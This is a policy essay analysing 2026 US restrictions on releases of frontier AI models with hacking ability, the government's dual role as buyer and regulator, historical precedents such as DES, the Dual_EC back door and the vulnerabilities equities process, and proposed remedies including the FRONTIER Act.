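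That was a reasonable doubt in mid-June, but the GPT-5.6 request weakened it considerably. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the request as settling whether the government was singling out Anthropic. It doesn't fully settle it, because the request came a week after the House members asked about unequal treatment, and officials may have become stricter with OpenAI partly to look consistent. The feud could also have affected how harshly Commerce acted, even if it wasn't the reason Commerce acted.

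The third explanation is **improvisation**. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Officials' behavior is good evidence for this view. Axios reported that Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were clashing over who should handle AI, and that key advisers were leaving. Kessler told Congress that the June 12 letter had gone through no interagency review. When a House member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

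Improvisation explains how the government acted better than why, because officials can improvise whether they have a sincere worry or a grudge. The most likely explanation is probably that the Amazon report caused real alarm and officials, lacking a proper procedure for dealing with it, used the strongest measure available. Their distrust of Anthropic may have made that choice easier.

### Where the buyer's interest fits badly

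A buyer's interest, as distinct from a feud, could lead an agency to punish a supplier that won't sell on its terms, or to keep a capability from others so that it stays valuable. Four facts count against one or both of these possibilities.

Commerce, which isn't one of the buyers, made the decision. Kessler testified that "is-informed" letters need no formal sign-off from the Pentagon, which does review ordinary export license applications. The Pentagon or the NSA could still have lobbied informally. They may have had more say over GPT-5.6, because Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to approve it.

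The NSA's testing teams also lost Mythos 5, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, according to an official cited by Defense One. This is some evidence that the NSA didn't arrange the controls for its own benefit, since it would presumably have protected its own access first. The evidence is limited, though, because the order itself didn't take the model from American users, and an NSA official who expected it to affect only foreigners could have supported it without expecting to lose anything. The agency may also have kept earlier versions.

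The government also held back OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's contract terms in February. This is strong evidence against the idea that officials were restricting models to punish suppliers that refused. It isn't evidence against the idea that they wanted to keep hacking tools scarce, since an agency with that motive would want to hold back every powerful model, whoever made it. One official's explanation sounds a little like that motive. The official told Axios, in remarks that Transformer quoted, that Fable had to stay locked down until the government's "national security apparatus" was hardened. Hardening government networks is a proper security goal, but on this account the public has to wait for access until the government is ready.

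The releases that followed don't fit the scarcity motive well. Fable was back on sale worldwide in less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public in two. An agency trying to preserve a secret advantage would have wanted a much longer delay.

### Licensing in practice

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can do something. The June order bans such a system for frontier models, and the White House insists that none exists. Analysts on the left and right call the result licensing anyway, because of the combined effect of its steps. A developer shows its model to the government before launch. Officials can ask it to limit the first customers to a list they approve, and they later signal that they have no further objection. If a developer ignored them, Commerce could force the model off the market within hours by sending a letter.

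The best evidence for this reading is Kessler's answer when asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the order. The pathway is therefore voluntary only in a weak sense, because companies that decline it risk restrictions on their models.

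The White House's denial is still correct about the law, because OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without breaking the June order. OpenAI might also have beaten an export-control letter in court, given the weaknesses Mayer Brown describes. But a lawsuit could take months, and a rival may surpass a frontier model in that time.

An ordinary licensing system would also give developers protections this arrangement lacks, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight and objects mainly to the absence of agreed thresholds and formal tests. Anthropic similarly said, even on the day of the shutdown, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

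The arrangement covers only models that American officials can reach. The August framework leaves out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese ones. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Coding skill is related to hacking skill, though not identical to it. As such models become more capable, the government gains less security from holding back American ones, but keeps the same power over American developers.

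### Leverage without a threat

Suppose a developer is negotiating with a military agency that wants it to drop a limit on surveillance, while the developer's next model is under government review. Nobody at the agency makes a threat or even mentions the review. But the developer knows that the agency officials' colleagues are advising on the release, that no public rule limits how long they may take, and that a hostile official could find a reason for more testing, so it gives up the limit. An outsider would see an ordinary concession in a contract negotiation and find no record of a threat.

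The sums make this plausible. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a hold on its newest model cost it a tenth of that each day (an invented figure), a 19-day hold would cost about $350 million, well above the $200 million ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon award. A developer can give up military contracts fairly easily, but not its own product launches.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicted something like this before the June 12 order. It argued that the administration governs by controlling access to things companies need, which lets it "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules". It added that large developers may not mind, since those with good access to the White House can gain more from influencing officials' discretionary decisions than from clear rules that apply to everyone.

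There is no public evidence that anyone has used a release decision this way. The reported conditions for Fable's return concern security, testing and reporting. None involves Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, although officials had a good opportunity in June to reopen the dispute over those limits. But Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls, so Anthropic has to consider Commerce's reaction whenever it deals with another part of the government.

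If OpenAI agreed to lift the exclusion that keeps its services from the NSA while one of its models was under review, Congress would have good reason to ask both sides for their correspondence, although the timing alone wouldn't prove pressure.

### Decisions since July

As of early December 2026, no comparable public hold on a later model has come to light. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a successor that the company now sells to individuals and businesses. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review under the August framework. It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 went through the framework, or what the government decided about either model. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers.

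The quiet could mean that the process works. Altman predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood what officials wanted. It could also mean that developers make the changes they expect officials to demand before anyone asks. An outsider could not tell which was happening, and the second would leave even less evidence of pressure than the disputes in June did.

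### How far the record can settle motive

The public record rules out the simplest explanations. A grudge against Anthropic can't explain the limits on GPT-5.6, and a carefully considered security policy would not have needed a novel legal theory, sent late on a Friday without interagency review. The record can't show whether a buyer's interest contributed to either decision, because the people who would know have not released what they wrote at the time.

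A few documents would narrow the question a great deal. Commerce's risk assessment of Fable would be the most useful, especially its date, since an assessment written after June 12 would suggest that officials acted first and justified the decision later. CAISI's results for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the same tests would show whether officials treated the more dangerous models more strictly. Messages between Commerce, the Pentagon and the NSA from June 9 to June 12 would show whether a buyer had asked for the controls.

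## Compare with agencies that held both roles before

The files that would explain why officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 may stay closed for years. Older conflicts of this kind are better documented because courts, Congress or leakers eventually obtained the files. Four American cases, involving nuclear power, civilian encryption, software flaws and satellite images, are similar enough to be useful.

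### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on atomic technology. The law emphasized weapons and secrecy and left no room for private commercial use, according to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over part of the AEC's work. In 1954 Congress let private companies into the field. The AEC then had to make nuclear weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety, and regulation got the least money and attention.

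The AEC's job of getting reactors built conflicted with its job of regulating them, because a costly safety rule could discourage utilities from ordering reactors. According to the NRC, more and more critics charged during the 1960s that the AEC's rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment.

Outsiders and the AEC's own staff exposed the problem. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not reviewing environmental effects as a new law required. In hearings that began the next year, some AEC researchers testified that they doubted the agency's assumptions about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown.

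By 1974, supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that one agency shouldn't both promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission that October. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a second new agency took over research and weapons. That agency became part of the Energy Department in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

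Assessments of the split differ. The NRC (2014) credits it with making oversight of the industry credible, but the NRC is judging the split that created it. President Carter's commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted, found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Although Congress had changed the regulator's legal duties, many of the same people were still doing the work.

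The split also covered only civilian nuclear power. The Energy Department went on making weapons material and judging the safety of its own plants. In the 1980s the public learned of serious contamination at sites such as Hanford in Washington State and Rocky Flats in Colorado. Congress created an outside safety board for these plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations. The weapons plants are the more worrying precedent for the NSA and the Pentagon, because after Congress dealt with the agency's oversight of private companies, it took fourteen more years to do anything comparable about the government's own plants.

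Separation can also weaken over time. Wellock and Boyle describe failed attempts in the early 1980s to dismantle both successor agencies. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide license applications by fixed deadlines and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order pushes the NRC some way back toward promoting nuclear power, though the agencies remain separate.

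### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so strong public encryption can hinder the first job while helping the second. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a single encryption method for the government's unclassified data. It asked the NSA to help judge the candidates because the NSA had nearly all of the government's encryption expertise. The NSA chose not to submit its own design because "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust" in one, the agency's Richard George recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

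IBM submitted the winning design. The bureau published it for comment in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. By then critics suspected the NSA of weakening it in two ways.

One suspicion was about the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker with no better method can try them all. Each added bit doubles that work, so the 64-bit key that designers first proposed for DES would have taken 2^8 = 256 times as long to search.

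Experts at a 1976 workshop couldn't agree on how safe a 56-bit key was. The bureau's officials said a key search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a special machine costing $10 million to $12 million could finish in six months to ten years. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. With a 64-bit key, that machine would have needed 256 days.

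The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) of its staff's investigation largely clears the NSA. It concludes that the agency "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but did not tamper with the design of DES, and that IBM made the decisions. Most of the scientists the staff consulted expected DES to be secure for at least five to ten years. The NSA had also recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money, which it is unlikely to have done if it thought foreign governments could already break it.

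The other suspicion was about the S-boxes, the tables inside DES that scramble the data. The NSA had helped indirectly with them, and it asked IBM not to discuss some of its test findings. Because the tables were unexplained and a codebreaking agency wanted them to stay that way, some outsiders concluded that the tables hid a secret way in.

They were wrong about the S-boxes. Around 1990 academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a technique in which an attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the differences spread. DES turned out to resist it unusually well because its designers had already known about it. They had kept the technique secret, and the NSA's silence had hidden DES's resistance to it.

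The suspicion about the key length has held up better. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the history in 2014, knew of no technical justification for the cut from 64 bits to 56, which didn't make DES faster. He thought the cut might be an early sign of the agency's mixed motives. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days.

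The two changes make sense together if the NSA wanted a standard that nobody could break cheaply but an agency with an enormous budget might eventually break. That is a guess about motive, and the Senate staff found nothing to prove it. The case does show that a dual-role agency can improve a product and limit it at the same time, and that outsiders who can't see its reasons may misjudge both changes.

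### A random-number generator with a back door

The NSA's second intervention in civilian encryption went much worse. Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so software makes them with a generator that turns a small amount of true randomness into a long series of random-looking numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal number, called its state, which changes at every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all the later numbers and the keys made from them.

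The NSA designed a generator called Dual_EC that relied on two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but nobody has a practical way on today's computers to take two points and find the number that turns one into the other.

Small whole numbers show how such constants could hide a back door:

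1. The designer picks a secret number, 3, and a constant, Q = 7. The other constant is their product, P = 3 × 7 = 21. The designer publishes P and Q and keeps the 3.
2. A user's generator has a secret state of 5. It multiplies the state by Q and puts out 5 × 7 = 35.
3. The generator multiplies the same state by P to get its next state, 5 × 21 = 105.
4. The designer sees the output, 35, and multiplies it by the secret 3. The result is 105, the user's next state.
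5. The designer can now calculate the next output, 105 × 7 = 735, and every output after that.

Anyone could find the 3 by dividing 21 by 7, but nobody can do the equivalent division with points on a curve, so only someone who knew the secret from the start can use the back door. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, but this barely protects the user. As Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains, the attacker tries at most 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities and checks each against the next output. A computer can do this quickly.

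A secret number links any such P and Q, and the danger is that somebody knows it. A designer can remove that danger by deriving P and Q from a public random procedure, which leaves no opportunity to plant a secret.

The NSA didn't do that. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who was working on the industry version of the standard, where Q had come from. Johnson replied that there was another way to generate it but "NSA kyboshed this idea". *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the email. Members of the industry committee learned of the possible back door in 2005. The NSA told them it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.

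NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the NSA's constants. The standard let users generate their own, but products that did so couldn't be certified. That spring, researchers had shown that the generator's output was slightly biased. Discarding more bits of each output would have fixed this and also closed the back door. The NSA said the fix wasn't needed, and NIST accepted this.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the back door publicly in August 2007. NIST kept the generator, saying it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. Dozens of certified products included it, although most cryptographers assumed nobody would use such a slow and suspect method. It was also the default in a widely sold software library from the company RSA. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default.

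Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days of the first reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC, and it later removed the generator from the standard. Nobody outside the NSA has produced the secret number, so the evidence is still circumstantial. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had planted the back door.

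The generator harmed people other than the NSA's targets. Felten warned in 2014 that someone could change the Q in a product to get a private back door. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper found unauthorized changes in its firewall software, and researchers established that intruders had replaced Q. Juniper had used alternative constants even before the intrusion, although Kelsey had said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody did. An intelligence agency that weakens a product for its own use can't be sure that others won't exploit the weakness.

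### What NIST changed

The failure was partly NIST's. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, outside experts reported that NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on staff at the time. One NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked whether there was a back door when it should have asked whether to adopt a method that could have one.

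NIST's formal independence was also weaker than it looked. Under a 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA, either agency could take a dispute over a proposed technique to cabinet level, and no action could follow until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought the NSA might have seen this as a veto. A 2010 agreement dropped the provision but kept a joint review before publication to make sure NIST's techniques were consistent with national security.

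The advisory committee told NIST to hire more experts, hold open competitions where possible, and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2014) listed the removal of Dual_EC among its responses, and NIST (2015) reported changes to its investments and procedures. NIST also began requiring its standards to credit the NSA's contributions. According to NIST, the new procedures became final in March 2016. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA.

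Nobody has found a comparable back door in a later NIST standard. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because the Snowden documents came out seven years after NIST published Dual_EC. NIST's open competition for encryption that resists quantum computers is better evidence, since academics from many countries designed the candidates and attacked each other's work in public. But NIST had run a similar competition to replace DES before Dual_EC, so it already knew how to do this well and still deferred to the NSA when it lacked the expertise and time.

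### The vulnerabilities equities process

When a government agency finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, who will usually fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into foreign computers. Since 2010, officials have been supposed to make this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), in which "equities" means the agencies' competing interests.

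The members include the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy departments. The 2017 charter also lists Treasury and Commerce. An agency that finds a flaw sends it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat run by the NSA. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other members, and they have five days to respond. If they can't agree, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to report it. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider every year, or sooner if they learn that criminals or foreign governments are using it.

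The charter's criteria include how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. Members weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

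The full process barely operated from 2010 to 2013, when the NSA internally reviewed the software flaws it held, Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said in Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Officials revealed the process only in 2014, while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. The government released the first charter in 2016 in response to a lawsuit. It published the second in November 2017, after losing control of classified hacking tools that others then used in attacks around the world, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

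The government has published one year of figures. In fiscal 2023 it disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them new and 10 that it had kept in earlier years, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It didn't publish how many it kept.

Without that number, the published figure of 39 doesn't show what share of flaws officials kept. Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The figure is consistent with that rate, but also with a much lower one. If they disclosed 90% of the new flaws in 2023, they reviewed about 32 and kept 3. If they disclosed half, they reviewed 58 and kept 29.

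The 90% figure also leaves out flaws that never reach the board. An agency that buys a flaw under a nondisclosure agreement, or gets one from a foreign partner under a similar arrangement, doesn't have to submit it for review. The most valuable flaws could well be among these, though outsiders can't check. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many disclosed flaws the makers fixed, so the board can't know how much good its disclosures have done.

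Critics also object that nobody on the board represents the public. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zetter Zero Day that the public can't see how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubted that any board could judge the risks well, because even software makers often don't know where other companies have embedded their code. Almost none of the process is written into law. Congress requires yearly reports and notice of changes, but a president could reverse the preference for disclosure without a vote in Congress.

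Still, the process has probably improved matters. Agencies with defensive missions get a say, a decision to keep a flaw expires after a year unless the board renews it, and in 2023 the board reversed itself ten times. Outsiders don't know whether those flaws were still useful, which limits what the reversals show about restraint. A 2017 RAND study found that flaws in one collection typically survived for about seven years, so an agency can get a lot of use out of a flaw before giving it up.

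AI strains the process because it makes flaws much easier to find. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel 2026) argues that the expected surge in flaws requires the government to change how it decides which ones to keep secret. If models found 10,000 flaws a year for the member agencies, the board would face about 40 every working day. The Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws raises a related difficulty, because the VEP mainly covers flaws that the government finds or acquires, not ones that companies report for repair.

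### Satellite images

The satellite case looks most like AI on paper. Private companies build and operate imaging satellites and sell the images to farmers, insurers, newspapers and governments. Under a 1992 law, the Commerce Department licenses the companies, but the defense secretary determines which license conditions national security requires. The Pentagon has also been one of the industry's largest customers, through its mapping agency, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

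The government had reserved the power, known in the industry as shutter control, to make companies stop taking or selling images of an area during a crisis. The Pentagon didn't use this power when the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001. Instead, the mapping agency paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to images of the area from Ikonos, the commercial satellite with the sharpest pictures then on sale.

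The purchase had the same effect as a ban, because newspapers and aid groups couldn't buy the pictures. Critics suspected that the Pentagon wanted to stop reporters from checking bomb damage and civilian deaths. The Pentagon could answer that detailed pictures might show an enemy where American troops were, and that it needed the images itself. The purchase gave the company no reason to complain, whereas a formal order might have led to a lawsuit over press freedom. The press reported the deal within days, and the Pentagon let it lapse after about two months.

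No inquiry or new law followed, but the licensing rules changed for another reason. American companies had complained for years that slow security reviews and limits on image quality were helping foreign competitors. In 2019 Commerce proposed new rules that the industry considered too strict, and in May 2020 it issued much looser ones. Under the 2020 rules, a company whose images are no better than those already on sale abroad faces few restrictions. If its images are better than anything on the market, the government can impose extra temporary conditions, which generally last no more than three years.

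The new test depends on whether keeping an American company out of the market would achieve anything, which Commerce can check by looking at what foreign companies sell. This is useful because the result doesn't depend on how much the Pentagon would like to keep a capability scarce. In 2023 Commerce lifted 39 of the temporary conditions, so at least some of them did expire.

It's harder to tell how much the rules contributed to the industry's growth since then, because satellites and launches also became much cheaper. The Pentagon may also have accepted looser rules partly out of self-interest, since it depends on commercial images and benefits when the companies selling them do well.

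### Visibility, veto and cost

The cases differ in who could see what the agency was doing, who could overrule it, and what it gave up by holding back. Holding back means regulating strictly, leaving encryption strong or disclosing a security flaw in the first four rows, and letting others buy the images in the last two.

| Case | Who could see the decision? | Who could overrule the agency? | What did restraint cost it? |
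|---|---|---|---|
| AEC safety rules | The public saw the rules but not the staff's doubts | Courts and Congress | Slower growth of an industry it had to promote |
| DES | Anyone could study the design; the reasons were secret | The standards bureau, which had little expertise | Harder codebreaking |
| Dual_EC | Anyone could study the constants; their origin was secret | NIST, which deferred | Probably a back door |
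| Software flaws | Member agencies; Congress gets yearly reports | Other members, by vote | A hacking tool |
| Afghanistan images | Anyone, within days | Pentagon leaders and the president | Secrecy around the war, though it saved about $1.9 million a month |
| Imaging licenses | The public sees the rules; companies see their own conditions | The president; Commerce can contest some conditions | Less control over what enemies and reporters can see |

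Outsiders or dissenting staff exposed every serious problem in the table, and they found problems fastest when they had something to examine. Researchers spotted the possible back door in Dual_EC by 2005, before NIST had published its standard, because the constants were in the drafts. The VEP had existed for more than a decade before outsiders saw a count of disclosed flaws, and they still can't tell from it how many the government kept. The NSA's threshold for covered models is less open than Dual_EC was, because developers can't see the benchmark.

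A duty is easier to enforce when a generalist can check it than when only the agency's own experts understand it. A right to overrule the agency did little good without the expertise to use it. NIST could have refused the NSA's constants in 2006 and had two good reasons to do so. By contrast, judges in the Calvert Cliffs case didn't need to understand reactors to see that the AEC had skipped a review required by law.

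Cost mattered most in the 2001 purchase, the only case in which an agency paid cash to restrict other people. Every month, someone at the Pentagon had to decide whether secrecy over Afghanistan was still worth $1.9 million. When an agency restricts a product by order, the company and its customers bear nearly all the burden, so the agency has little reason to ask whether the restriction is still worth it.

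### Where the likeness to AI fails

None of the older agencies faced an industry like today's AI developers. The AEC oversaw a technology that the government had invented and at first owned, and the NSA had almost all the expertise in encryption when it advised on DES. Congress could split the AEC and give each half people who understood reactors. Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, so an overseer separated from the NSA would have to rely on those companies for much of its knowledge and could take on their bias in place of a government buyer's.

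Most use of AI is also civilian, which makes it harder for an agency to restrict. In 2001 the Pentagon could afford to buy every Ikonos picture of Afghanistan. Anthropic took in about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 3,000 times the price of those pictures, so no agency could quietly buy exclusive use of a leading model. It would have to restrict access through legal power or pressure. That would anger millions of customers, who are a stronger lobby than the newspapers and aid groups were in 2001.

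AI is also harder to divide between overseers than nuclear technology was. Reactors that made weapons material were mostly separate from reactors that made electricity, so Congress could assign them to different overseers. The same frontier model can write a hospital's software, find flaws in it and attack it. Rules for military use and public release therefore apply to the same product, and the people who test it for one purpose also learn about the other.

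The software-flaw process only partly fits AI. Knowledge of a flaw loses most of its value once someone fixes it, while a model that finds flaws can keep finding new ones. Releasing the model gives that ability to attackers and defenders at once. The government also can't keep a model's abilities to itself the way it can with a flaw, because the developer knows about them first.

Satellite licensing is the closest match because private companies build the satellites, civilians are among the customers, and the Pentagon both buys and advises. But the test in the 2020 rules would be harder to apply to AI. Image sharpness can be measured, and anyone can compare two companies' pictures of the same street. Testers comparing the hacking ability of a Chinese open-weight model and an American one could get different results depending on which tasks they choose and how hard they try, and the NSA would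 be among the testers.

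## Choose a remedy and test it

Anyone choosing a remedy should first identify which kind of restriction seems doubtful: limits on the agency's own use, limits on other people's access, or required safety properties. For example, a remedy that stops the NSA from keeping a hacking tool scarce may do nothing about the Pentagon's own surveillance.

| Remedy | Own use | Others' access | Safety properties |
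|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or independent body decides | Little, unless a statute gives it power over the agencies | A lot | Some |
| Wall between testers and operators | Almost none | Some | Some |
| Recusal during a dispute with a supplier | None | Some, for that supplier | Little |
| Publication of contracts and reasons | Some | Some | Little |
| Review by courts, auditors or Congress | Some | A lot, if developers can sue | Little |
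| Limits on use in statute | A lot | None | Some |

These ratings are rough judgments. Any of the six remedies can be formally adopted without changing any decisions, so an outsider needs to know how to recognize failure.

### The case for security agencies in the lead

Testing how well an AI model can hack requires people who can hack. A tester who doesn't know how to prompt the model, or which tools to give it, will get less out of it than a foreign intelligence service would, and may pass a dangerous model as safe. The NSA's staff break into defended networks as part of their job. They also know from secret intelligence what Chinese and Russian hackers can already do, so they can tell whether a model would add much to those hackers' abilities.

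An unreleased model is also worth stealing, and the NSA already has the secure buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff to guard one. A new civilian body might need years to get these, while developers release new models every few months.

The agency's stake may even improve its judgment. It would share the blame if a model it had approved helped a foreign government break into American networks, including its own. It also needs tools that work, and by using a model every day it will find faults that a 30-day test would miss. An overseer with no use for AI is also biased, because it loses nothing by rejecting a model.

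All this makes a convincing case for having the NSA test models, but a much weaker one for letting it decide what happens to them. The NSA's expertise in hacking gives it no special knowledge of whether the benefit to hospitals and software makers justifies the risk. Because a buyer needs sound tools, it also cares more about whether a model breaks down than about whether it refuses requests.

The other advantages are easier to share than they seem. Civilian testers can work in classified facilities, as CAISI's agreements already allow, and they can acquire the skills. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, partly for hacking ability, and published the results. Those models were far weaker than Mythos, though, so testing them was easier.

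### Testing at the NSA, deciding elsewhere

The obvious compromise is for the NSA to run the tests while a civilian body sets the threshold and makes the decision. The NSA would hand over its full logs as well as its conclusions. Hacking results are fairly easy to check, because a log shows whether the model got into the system. An agency that wanted to find a model dangerous would find it hard to fake a break-in, but it could pick unusually easy tasks or try harder with one company's model than with another's. The civilian body would therefore need a say over the tasks and enough skilled staff to repeat some of them.

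Without such staff, the compromise would fail as NIST did when it accepted the NSA's random-number generator. The sign of failure would be that the civilian body's rulings always match the NSA's recommendations and its stated reasons paraphrase them. A few disagreements in both directions would be reassuring.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a different arrangement in October 2026. The Pentagon would name outside assessors from the federally funded research centers that already do technical work for it, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. According to the proposal, these centers don't depend on developers for funding and so have no stake in whether a model gets the covered label.

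But they depend on Pentagon funding, and the NSA sponsors one of the centers the proposal names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The plan would help catch technical mistakes, but it would do little to make the assessor independent of the buyer. NIST sponsors a cybersecurity research center of the same type, which might be a better choice.

### A civilian decision-maker

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is Congress's most detailed plan for having a civilian agency lead AI oversight. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write safety rules and license private organizations that assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident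 of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, but not the NSA or the Pentagon.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. A buyer that wanted to hold back a dangerous model would then have to persuade Commerce in writing.

But the bill does almost nothing about the agencies' own use, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". An order can also apply to particular people or purposes, so the secretary could bar the public from using a model while letting the NSA keep its access. Commerce might also avoid the bill by restricting a model on some other ground, such as its value to foreign spies, which was one basis for the June letter to Anthropic.

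The private assessors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill doesn't require them to be independent of government buyers, so a company that earned most of its income from the Pentagon could apply for a license.

Under one provision, a developer that supplies a model confidentially for national security reasons could delay publishing its safety report only if it sent the report to the under secretary. Commerce would then learn about the military's versions of models, which the public never sees.

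The *FRONTIER Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is still in committee (LegiScan, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The known changes concern incident reports, AI that helps build other AI, and state laws. Trahan's outline of November 19 would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). None of these changes addresses buyers. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

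The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) goes further and points to an independent authority that would test advanced models and perhaps license them. Only Congress could create and fund one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree that an agency would need a new statute to require approval of models, because courts are wary of agencies that claim sweeping powers under old laws. They also warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write the first rules, during which developers may release several models.

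### The same president

A civilian agency may be no more independent than the NSA if it answers to the same president. Events in 2026 strongly support this objection, and none of them required an intelligence agency to intervene. Commerce, a civilian department, forced Fable 5 off the market without interagency review. White House officials planned to supervise CAISI's senior staff themselves. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials by June, according to the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center also describes reports that David Sacks, who had already left his job as White House AI czar, helped hold up the June order. Sacks dropped his opposition after the government's review period shrank from 90 days to 30.

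The objection confuses independence from the buyer with independence from the president. Moving a decision to Commerce makes it independent of the buyer, because Commerce officials don't lose a hacking tool when a model goes on sale. But the move does little to protect the decision from a president who dislikes a developer or wants something from one.

Congress could give an independent commission's members fixed terms, but these may not protect them from being fired. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a reason. Written findings, deadlines and court review are probably better protection against a president, because they apply to whoever holds the power. A civilian lead agency is still worth having to counter the bias that comes from an agency's mission. Signs that it had fallen under political control might include the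 reversal of a decision soon after a White House meeting, or the removal of its head after a finding that the president disliked.

### Walls and recusal

A wall inside the NSA would give testers and operators separate staff, managers and computer systems. Operators couldn't use a model that a developer had submitted for review, and testers couldn't tell operators about flaws they found in it. This would mostly help with limits on others' access, since the testers would have less reason to care whether the operators lose a tool. It would also protect the developer's secrets. But testers would lose some of the operators' knowledge, which is a main reason for using the NSA.

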